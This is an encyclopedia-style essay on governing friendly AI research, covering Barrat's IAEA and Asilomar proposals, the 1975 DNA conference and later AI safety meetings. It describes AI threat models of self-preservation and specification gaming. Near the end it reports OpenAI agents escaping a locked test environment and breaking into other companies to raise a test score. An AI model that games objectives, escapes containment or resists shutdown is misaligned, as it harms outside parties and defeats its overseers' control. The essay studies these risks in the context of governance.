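# Governing friendly AI research through an international agency, Asilomar-style meetings and security partnerships

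## Friendly AI and James Barrat's 2014 proposals

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence of human level or above that is designed not to harm people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, coined the term around 2001, when no machine was close to that level, and for more than a decade only a few small groups worked on the problem. Governing this research means deciding who must take precautions, who checks that they have, and what happens when a developer does not.

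In 2013 the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat warned in *Our Final Invention* that AI could match and then surpass human intelligence in as little as a decade. He suggested some remedies the next year in an interview with Smithsonian magazine, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* He wanted AI makers to share ideas about security through a partnership resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also wanted AI researchers to hold a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where biologists set safety rules for their own work in 1975. He described these proposals in only a few sentences, too few to amount to a plan. Researchers and companies have since tried versions of the conference and the partnership, and scholars have drawn up detailed designs for an agency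 like the IAEA.

### What "friendly" means

The founding text on friendly AI is Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). It describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and analyses how its psychology might differ from a human's. The Alignment Forum's summary of the document, *Creating Friendly AI*, uses "Friendly" as a technical term for benevolent systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, so a chess program would be neither friendly nor unfriendly.

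Researchers today talk more often of aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what its developers and users intend. This is close to friendliness, but an aligned system could still hurt a great many people if its developers intended it to. The difference matters for governance because an inspector looking for badly designed machines would want different evidence from one looking for ill-intentioned owners.

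### Why its advocates expected danger by default

Writers in this tradition thought an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. Their argument starts from an idea of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. A machine as clever as its designers could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on until people could no longer follow. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

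Steve Omohundro, an AI developer, argued in 2008 that such a machine would tend to protect itself and gather resources almost regardless of its goal. An unplugged machine can't play chess or pick stocks, so staying switched on serves nearly any goal, and so do energy and money. Barrat adopted nearly all of this argument. He has since overstated it by saying that Omohundro proved it mathematically. Omohundro reasoned from the economic theory of rational agents, and his conclusion applies to a real system only to the extent that the system behaves like one of those agents.

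Stating a goal is also difficult, because an AI can meet the goal its designers specified without doing what they wanted. Yudkowsky gave two examples in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI whose fixed aim is a "reward button" that users press when it pleases them may fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers that represent total reward. An AI trained on the problem of making humans smile may end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and make those instead.

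The advocates thought unsafe machines were easier to build than safe ones. If the two were equally hard, policymakers would have less reason to worry, since careful developers might finish first. Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki entry on the 2001 text, says that friendliness takes deep understanding, whereas programmers who understand less can compensate with powerful computers. Cheaper computing therefore makes AI easier to build relative to friendly AI. If that is right, waiting favours careless developers, and one laboratory's good conduct does not protect people from the others.

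Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, reviewed Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention*, in a 2013 Scientific American blog post and reported that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. The specialists in human-level AI whom he had surveyed in 2009 disagreed about what would happen and when. Baum was "not so sure" that Barrat was right, but thought that even an outside chance of so large an event deserved serious attention. That chance was also enough to justify governing the research.

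### What Barrat proposed

Barrat came to the subject in 2000, when he interviewed the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Clarke told him that humans would probably have to compete with super-intelligent machines for survival, and would not win.

By 2014 Barrat was asking for a public-private partnership that would bring AI makers together to share ideas about security. He described it to Smithsonian magazine as "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations". He had just praised Omohundro's scaffolding technique, in which a provably safe AI helps to build the next generation of AI, and each generation passes on its safety by helping to build the one after. So by "security" he seems to have meant methods for keeping the machines themselves safe, rather than keeping thieves and hackers out, though one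 organisation could deal with both.

His other proposal had a more definite model, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. By his account, researchers who were splicing together DNA from different organisms suspended their work, met at Asilomar and agreed on basic protocols, such as not tracking the DNA out of the laboratory on their shoes. He credited their guidelines with the genetically modified crops and promising gene therapies that followed, and said that as far as anyone knew there had been no accidents. "It's time for an Asilomar Conference for A.I.," he concluded. Katja Grace, who wrote a case study of the meeting, similarly describes it as an international gathering mostly of scientists who designed safety guidelines, and adds that it ended an existing moratorium on some of the research. Barrat mentioned the biologists' pause but did not, in 2014, ask AI researchers to pause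 their own work.

*Our Final Invention* offers no detailed scheme. Baum called it "unfortunately quite weak" on solutions and counted about half a chapter on what anyone could do. He knew Barrat personally, the book cites his research, and he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and that features heavily in the book. These ties gave him reason to be kind, so his criticism is easier to believe.

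### The reasoning behind the proposals

Barrat did not set out his argument in order, but one can put it together from his answers:

1. Advanced AI resembles nuclear fission in that people can put it to very good or very harmful uses. As early signs of harm he cited the mining of phone and email records by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the drive towards weapons that kill without a human decision.
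2. Developers are racing each other. Human-level intelligence at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history, so Google, IBM and many smaller companies want it. Military agencies want it too, and by his count 56 nations were developing battlefield robots.
3. Knowledge about safety is thin and scattered. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were "almost alone" in addressing the problem. The AI makers he met knew about safety issues and wanted to help, but many of them had defence contracts and avoided anything that looked political.
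4. Nobody has a solution ready to install. Moral norms vary between cultures, change over time and depend on context, so programming ethics into a machine is extremely hard.
5. Therefore someone must bring the developers together, and must do it before the machines reach human level.

Barrat's proposals depend most on the claim he stated least directly, that knowledge about safety is scattered among developers. If developers cause harm because they do not know what the others know about safety, a meeting or a partnership is a sensible remedy. It is a much weaker one if they cause harm because they are racing, since a company may know which precaution to take and still skip it because it expects its rival to skip it. In that case, talking helps only if the developers make promises and can check that the others are keeping them. Presumably this is why Barrat thought of an inspectorate, although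 he said only that the members would share ideas.

The fission comparison also has a weakness. It illustrates that a technology can have good and harmful uses, but uranium has no goals, and nuclear inspectors guard against people who would put the material to a forbidden use. Barrat mostly feared a machine that does damage although its owners mean well. Inspectors on the nuclear model look for concealment, and an honest company with a badly designed system has nothing to conceal. To find its mistake, an inspector would need to know how to recognise an unsafe design, which researchers had not worked out.

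### The obstacles he named

Barrat acknowledged that his proposals might fail. Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets with competitors or the public. The US Department of Defense would not want to open its laboratories to China and Israel, and those countries would not want to open theirs to the Americans. He argued that public awareness therefore had to push policy towards openness and public-private partnerships.

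Company secrecy is easier to overcome than military secrecy, because a government can order a company on its own territory to open its files. A rival's defence ministry will open its files only under an agreement that both sides think is worth the exposure. Some safety rules also require no disclosure, as when a biologist promises to clean her shoes without revealing what she is working on.

Safety methods for AI are often hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that research which looks like alignment work also helps to make "much more capable models", and that the division is fuzzier than people think. Barrat's interviewer played him the clip on *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a programme from WXXI, a public broadcaster in Rochester, New York. If Altman is right, a company that shares its best safety ideas also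 helps its competitors improve their products, so the obstacle to sharing is greater than Barrat's remark about secrets suggested.

### Sharing and inspecting

In that one sentence about the IAEA, Barrat combined two functions that fit together badly, sharing ideas and inspecting. Sharing depends on trust, because people volunteer what they know, including their own mistakes, more freely when nobody in the room can punish them. Inspectors have to assume that somebody may be lying, so they need rights of access, a standard to inspect against and some consequence for failing. An engineer who would happily describe a near-accident to colleagues at other companies may keep quiet if one of the listeners can shut down her project. One organisation can do both jobs, but it has to keep them separate.

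Later proposals tend to adopt only one of these approaches. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* calls for a standing forum where AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which emerging capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The forum would be a version of the 2014 partnership without the inspectors. The paper followed a meeting of more than 100 experts that the center held at the Asilomar conference grounds.

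Barrat, by contrast, has come to favor stricter controls. *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, his summary of his second book, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), still asked only in general terms for oversight, regulation and transparency. On WXXI in May 2026, he still wanted an IAEA for AI, but now he meant a body that approves projects before they start and carries out inspections. He said of AI development that "we should stop everything until we've got that". He also said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without the IAEA's approval, but national regulators license the plants.

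Barrat had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, for two reasons. First, he admitted that he had expected a government body such as the NSA, with its large secret budget, to reach human-level AI first, and had not foreseen that private companies would lead. Corporations had been an add-on to the nuclear model in 2014, but they were now the main thing to inspect. Second, he had lost faith in the knowledge that the partnership was supposed to pool. He said MIRI had worked on the safety problem for 20 years and had not got anywhere. If one accepts that harsh verdict, a partnership for sharing solutions has little point, and it makes sense that he now asked for a halt and for "a Los Alamos project" to find some, named after the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

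### Four questions for any mechanism

Barrat never said who would pay for the partnership or the conference, which countries would belong, or what powers either would have over a developer who stayed away. These omissions are understandable because he was answering a magazine's questions, but the success of such schemes depends on these details. The gaps become clear when one asks who takes part, what the mechanism covers, what it produces, and what happens to those who ignore it. The same four questions apply equally to a treaty, a set of company promises, or the public research grants that the legal scholar John McGinnis had recommended in 2010.

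| | Partnership (2014) | Conference (2014) | Agency (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | AI makers and some public body; he named no members | AI developers | Open, though he hoped that the US and China would cooperate |
| What does it cover? | Ideas about security | Safety in research | AI projects, before they start and while they run |
| What does it produce? | Shared knowledge | Basic safety protocols | Approvals and inspections |
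| What happens to those who ignore it? | Open | Open | Open; he wanted all development to stop until the agency exists |

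## How the 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for DNA research

The Asilomar conference that Barrat wanted AI researchers to copy lasted three and a half days in February 1975. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, agreed on how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of them had already stopped their riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, soon turned the conference's advice into rules. The first official guidelines came five years after the first objection.

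### One postponed experiment and a worldwide pause

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about her plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He telephoned Berg, who at first saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). But Mertz gave up the project, and by the autumn Berg had consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

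The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends, which join readily to any DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. When Boyer mentioned this at a conference in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

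By then Berg's own restraint protected nobody. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published an open letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

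- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins
- linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The pause had no inspectors or penalties, yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone observed it. It was fairly easy to keep because it covered only some experiments and researchers could expect a meeting within months to reconsider it. In France, a public funding body imposed a similar pause through its grant reviews. Researchers did not always follow other voluntary precautions. NIH had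 earlier asked outside laboratories to sign an agreement before receiving certain hybrid viruses, and a number of researchers broke it.

### Who came and how they decided

Berg invited about 90 Americans and another 60 people from 12 other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. A few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric, but nobody formally represented an organisation. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended. These details come from the history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson ran NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued its guidelines, so he had a stake in the story, but he worked from the conference tapes and interviewed participants on both sides.

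Few of the guests had experience with epidemic disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who did, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, noticed a lack of ecologists. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. Berg had invited one of the signers, who did not come, and the conference never formally discussed the letter.

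The participants disagreed widely, including about whether they needed rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, feared that such recommendations would become law. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about their legal liability, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks the warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves.

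The organisers spent that night writing a statement and had until noon to get it approved. Berg called the last vote as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, voted against the statement, but some of the support was weak. Anderson said later that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider the issues.

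### How the scheme matched precautions to risk

The organisers published the final version that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It rests on the principles that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

Containment could be physical or biological. Physical containment means using equipment and careful habits to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment means using bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry new DNA into a cell) that cannot spread to other hosts. At the meeting, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, championed biological containment, which still works after a spill. The organisers expected laboratories to relax the physical precautions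 as the weakened organisms improved.

| Level | When to use it | Main precautions, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Biologists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but probably not much more harmful than its parents | No pipetting by mouth; staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
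| Moderate | The experiment might produce a significant cause of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

An experiment's containment level depended mainly on where its DNA came from. Researchers could combine DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature at the minimal level. DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals usually needed the low level. Random DNA fragments from mammals and birds needed the moderate level and a weakened host, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The organisers wanted researchers to put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture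 that could make something harmful.

Mertz's abandoned experiment shows how a researcher would have used the scheme:

1. She wants to join DNA from SV40, an animal virus, to a bacterial plasmid and grow it in *E. coli*. The rules for animal viruses apply.
2. Those rules require a moderate-risk laboratory, so she needs gloves, safety cabinets, restricted access and inward airflow.
3. They also require a host and vector that demonstrably grow poorly outside the laboratory. In February 1975 biologists were still developing these, so she has to wait.
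4. She can start sooner if she purifies a piece of SV40 that demonstrably does not make cells cancerous. She may put that piece into an existing vector, still at the moderate level, and move to a low-risk laboratory once safer vectors arrive.
5. Before she begins, Berg, as head of the laboratory, must explain the hazards to everyone there and make sure that they are trained for emergencies.

The 1974 letter had asked biologists not to do certain experiments. The Asilomar scheme set out what would make some of these experiments acceptable, which gave biologists a reason to breed safer bacteria. Its weakness was that nobody could measure the risks. The organisers called their classifications interim and expected to raise or lower them with experience. They also recommended research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, which molecular biologists did not usually study.

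### How the advice became a condition of funding

The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The full guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4 and a level of biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK2, for example, required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the strain to animals to confirm its safety.

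The guidelines were not law. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they at first bound only researchers with NIH money, but a committee of federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from everyone the agencies funded. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so the threat to withhold a grant was serious. John McGinnis's later proposal for AI also relies on public grants. NIH also required each institution to have a biohazard committee, so some of the checking was done locally.

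NIH could change the rules without going to Congress. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978. It has since tightened them in some areas, and institutions that take NIH money must still follow them.

### Companies and cities

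Private companies took no NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, and Congress never passed a law that did. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that companies complied voluntarily. But some companies were also subject to local law.

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council stopped all recombinant DNA work in the city for three months. It appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. On the board's advice the council passed an ordinance in 1977 that required compliance with the NIH guidelines and banned P4 work. The National Library of Medicine's history overlooks this ordinance when it says that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

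Biologists complained, but at least one company came to like the rules. The biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. Its executives knew that the city was stricter than other places, but they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. They also preferred a city that had already settled its rules to neighbouring ones that might still ban the work, according to internal documents quoted in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules by 2024, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. In California, by contrast, Genentech looked for space in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere.

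The example of Cambridge weakens the argument that binding law would have crippled the field. It does not prove that law helped, because the universities would have attracted companies anyway.

### Why it worked in 1975

In 2004, Berg gave several reasons for the conference's success. The scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves, which won them public trust, and they acted before a permanent opposition had formed. They also had a strong incentive to compromise, because they wanted to resume their experiments and did not want outsiders to write the rules. He doubted that the same method would work for disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified food, where people disagree about values and have money at stake.

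The field was also small enough for Berg to invite much of its elite to one conference centre. An interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that a repeat is hard to imagine, because the tools are now cheap and widely available. It also helped that the bacteria, whatever they might do, started out in a flask in a known laboratory, where a biologist could put barriers around them.

The biologists reached their agreement just in time, before most of them had a company to protect. But the common claim that no commercial money was involved yet is only partly true. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the conference, and Yi found that Berg already knew of the plan. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new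 rules.

### The dispute over what it achieved

The historian Charles Weiner complained that the participants had discussed only whether the tools were safe and had excluded human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse. The campaign group GMWatch (2025) quotes him as saying the focus was "on the means, not the ends". Berg replied that those uses were far off in 1975, while the biologists had to decide at once whether planned experiments would make anyone ill. His reply is reasonable for gene therapy but less convincing for weapons, which governments were already worried about. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, came into force a month after the conference, although it has no system for checking compliance.

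Other critics say that the scientists regulated themselves to keep legislators out. The evidence partly supports this account of their motive. Berg acknowledged that the participants did not want to leave the rules to others, and he counted avoiding restrictive national legislation among the benefits. The best defence of self-regulation is that NIH could loosen its guidelines as soon as it learned that the early fears were exaggerated, whereas Congress might have taken much longer to amend a statute.

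Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge review board, thought the organisers should have asked health and environmental organisations for experts, though he admitted that they would have risked losing control of the agenda. That risk was real, since even 150 people with similar training barely reached agreement by lunchtime. But experts on infection might have settled some questions about *E. coli* before 1977.

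The argument revived at the fiftieth anniversary, when about 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers brought in younger researchers from around the world. Participants later published 27 "entreaties" on governing biotechnology, each supported by at least 30 of them, whereas the 1975 meeting had produced one set of rules. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners and academics challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy before it had ended. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that the legacy of 1975 lies in its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than in its particular rules. Imperiale and Casadevall called the 1975 effort "a remarkable success story", while Michigan Public's interviewee had come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones to decide how science proceeds.

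### Barrat's version of the story

Barrat's summary in Smithsonian magazine is broadly right, but the researchers suspended only certain experiments, and the conference statement does not include his rule about shoes. Its closest requirement is that people shower when leaving a high-risk laboratory. Barrat also omits biological containment, which the organisers considered the most important safeguard, and the role of grants in enforcing the rules.

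His claim that accidents were avoided needs qualification. In June 1982 a Biogen technician in Cambridge poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president took water samples from nearby sewers. Berg wrote in 2004 that hundreds of millions of experiments with the technology had caused no documented harm to public health, and that the scientists who had seen no risk had turned out to be right. If so, the rules did not prevent a disaster. They let the research continue while biologists found out how dangerous it was, and they helped to reassure the public. Nobody learned whether the rules would have contained a dangerous organism.

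## Meetings of AI researchers modelled on Asilomar

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, met at Asilomar in February 2009, five years before Barrat called for AI researchers to meet there. Researchers have since held several similar meetings. These meetings have produced principles, research agendas and a grant programme, but no binding rules for laboratories.

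| Meeting | Who took part | What it covered | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, Asilomar, 2009 | Leading AI researchers and a few scholars from other fields | Long-term dangers, nearer problems, ethics and law | An interim report with ideas for research |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | AI builders from universities and companies; economists, lawyers and ethicists | Research that would keep AI beneficial | An open letter, a research agenda and $10 million for grants |
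| Beneficial AI, Asilomar, 2017 | Just over 100 people from similar backgrounds | Research conduct, ethics and advanced AI | 23 principles |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Senior scientists from China and the West | Extreme risks | Red lines and requests to governments |
| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Over 100 experts, some from AI companies and government institutes | Technical safety research | Lists of research priorities |

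Nothing happens to a developer who ignores any of these documents, though the scientists in the International Dialogues have asked governments to change that.

### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panel saw value in research on how to verify what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

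The chairs picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They liked the association with the 1975 meeting and hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' report, but they thought the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had already paused some of their work, while progress in AI had been slow enough to disappoint its researchers.

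This judgment was reasonable given what the panel knew, since it had no dangerous experiment to postpone, but it did not last long. Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt "no high urgency" and had found outside warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Horvitz meanwhile turned the one-year exercise into a much longer one, which he described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

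### Puerto Rico and the first money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held its first conference in San Juan in January 2015. Unlike the 1975 Asilomar conference, it admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

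Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter asking for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first draft. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that more than 5,000 people signed it, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Facebook. The attached agenda divided the work into familiar engineering questions, such as whether a system meets its specification, whether that specification is right, and whether people can correct the system if they got it wrong.

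Elon Musk, who had attended, gave $10 million for research grants, and the institute invited applications soon after, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. This was the most concrete result of any of the meetings. But NIH could attach conditions to the risky experiments it funded, while Musk's money paid for safety research by people who wanted to do it and gave the institute no power over companies building AI systems.

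### How the 2017 conference wrote its principles

The institute went to Asilomar in January 2017 wanting an agreed text. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains the drafting:

1. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI and distilled them into a list of principles.
2. They surveyed the people attending, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the list heavily.
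3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list. They wrote some new principles and in several cases left competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed everybody on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

This procedure was more careful than the vote Paul Berg hurried through before lunch in 1975. However, a 90% threshold favours sentences that people can accept for different reasons. Under the Capability Caution principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, because there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but said this one bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI.

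The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Musk, Barrat, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. A 2023 California resolution, available in the legislation database LegiScan, reprints the principles in full.

An outsider could check compliance with a few of the Asilomar principles. If an AI system helps decide a court case, it should provide an explanation that a competent person can audit, so an auditor can ask for it. People should be able to see the data they generate, so a customer can request hers and see whether it arrives. If a system causes harm, someone should be able to find out why, which investigators can test only after the harm.

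The principles closest to friendly AI are much harder to check. Under one, highly autonomous systems should have goals that "can be assured to align with human values", but it includes no method for assuring this. Another would subject systems that improve themselves to "strict safety and control measures" without defining "strict". A visitor to a moderate-risk DNA laboratory in 1975 could see whether the staff wore gloves, but nobody could inspect a laboratory for a culture of trust, or establish that a company is building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

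### The promise not to cut corners

The fifth principle addresses the race that Barrat had worried about: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It contains no request to slow down. A company can release products as fast as it likes and still say that it cuts no corners, because the participants did not write the standards it would have to meet.

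Some people saw the difficulty immediately. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the institute, quotes Musk as saying that if you do not race, your rivals "will crush you". Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be hard to police the principle except through people accepting it.

The signatories' companies later competed hard. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's training, citing competition as well as safety. Quartz reported that year that chatbot makers, to stay ahead of rivals, were releasing products they admitted were flawed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited its own principles in an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The institute has since moved further from voluntary principles.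 In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The institute counts 134,015 signatures on that statement.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI developers, including Amodei, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The Decoder notes that the signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that they saw every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone.

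A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. The fifth principle is too loose for anyone to prove that a particular signatory broke it, but nine years after the field's leaders had agreed to cooperate, more than a thousand employees in the field were saying that they had no way to slow down together.

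### Chinese and Western scientists draw red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in Oxford in 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The organisers invite scientists instead of defence ministries to try to avoid the mistrust between rival countries. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research group FAR.AI, ran the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended that meeting.

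According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the participants in Beijing said that AI systems should never copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators or carry out cyberattacks autonomously. These prohibitions are a better basis for rules than most of the 2017 principles, because somebody could find evidence of copying and hacking in a computer's logs. Power-seeking is vaguer, however, and deception is by nature hard to observe.

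The Venice meeting added a way to enforce the lines. Frontier developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system will not cross them, and states could refuse market access to those who do not comply, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also asked for independent audits and research into verification, as AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) summarises. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety reverses the usual burden of proof. The threat of losing a market could secure compliance as grants did for NIH, but only states can carry it out. OpenAI's escaped agents look like a case of the autonomous hacking the scientists wanted to rule out, but the dialogues have no authority to investigate or penalise the company.

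In September 2025, a wider group of Nobel laureates and AI developers called on governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement, but did not say what the lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that many of them had also signed the earlier list, so they probably left out the details to gain support, much as the 2017 organisers had chosen wording that nearly everyone could accept.

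### Singapore settles for a research agenda

The Singapore Consensus has more modest aims. In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together AI experts to agree on which safety research matters most. Over 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article giving the government's view. The experts divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

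A second meeting in May 2026 added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. Contributors to the new edition came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in a personal capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that competitors can share much of this research with little or no disadvantage to themselves, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Sam Altman has said that alignment research also makes models more capable, which suggests that this exception could cover a large part of the research.

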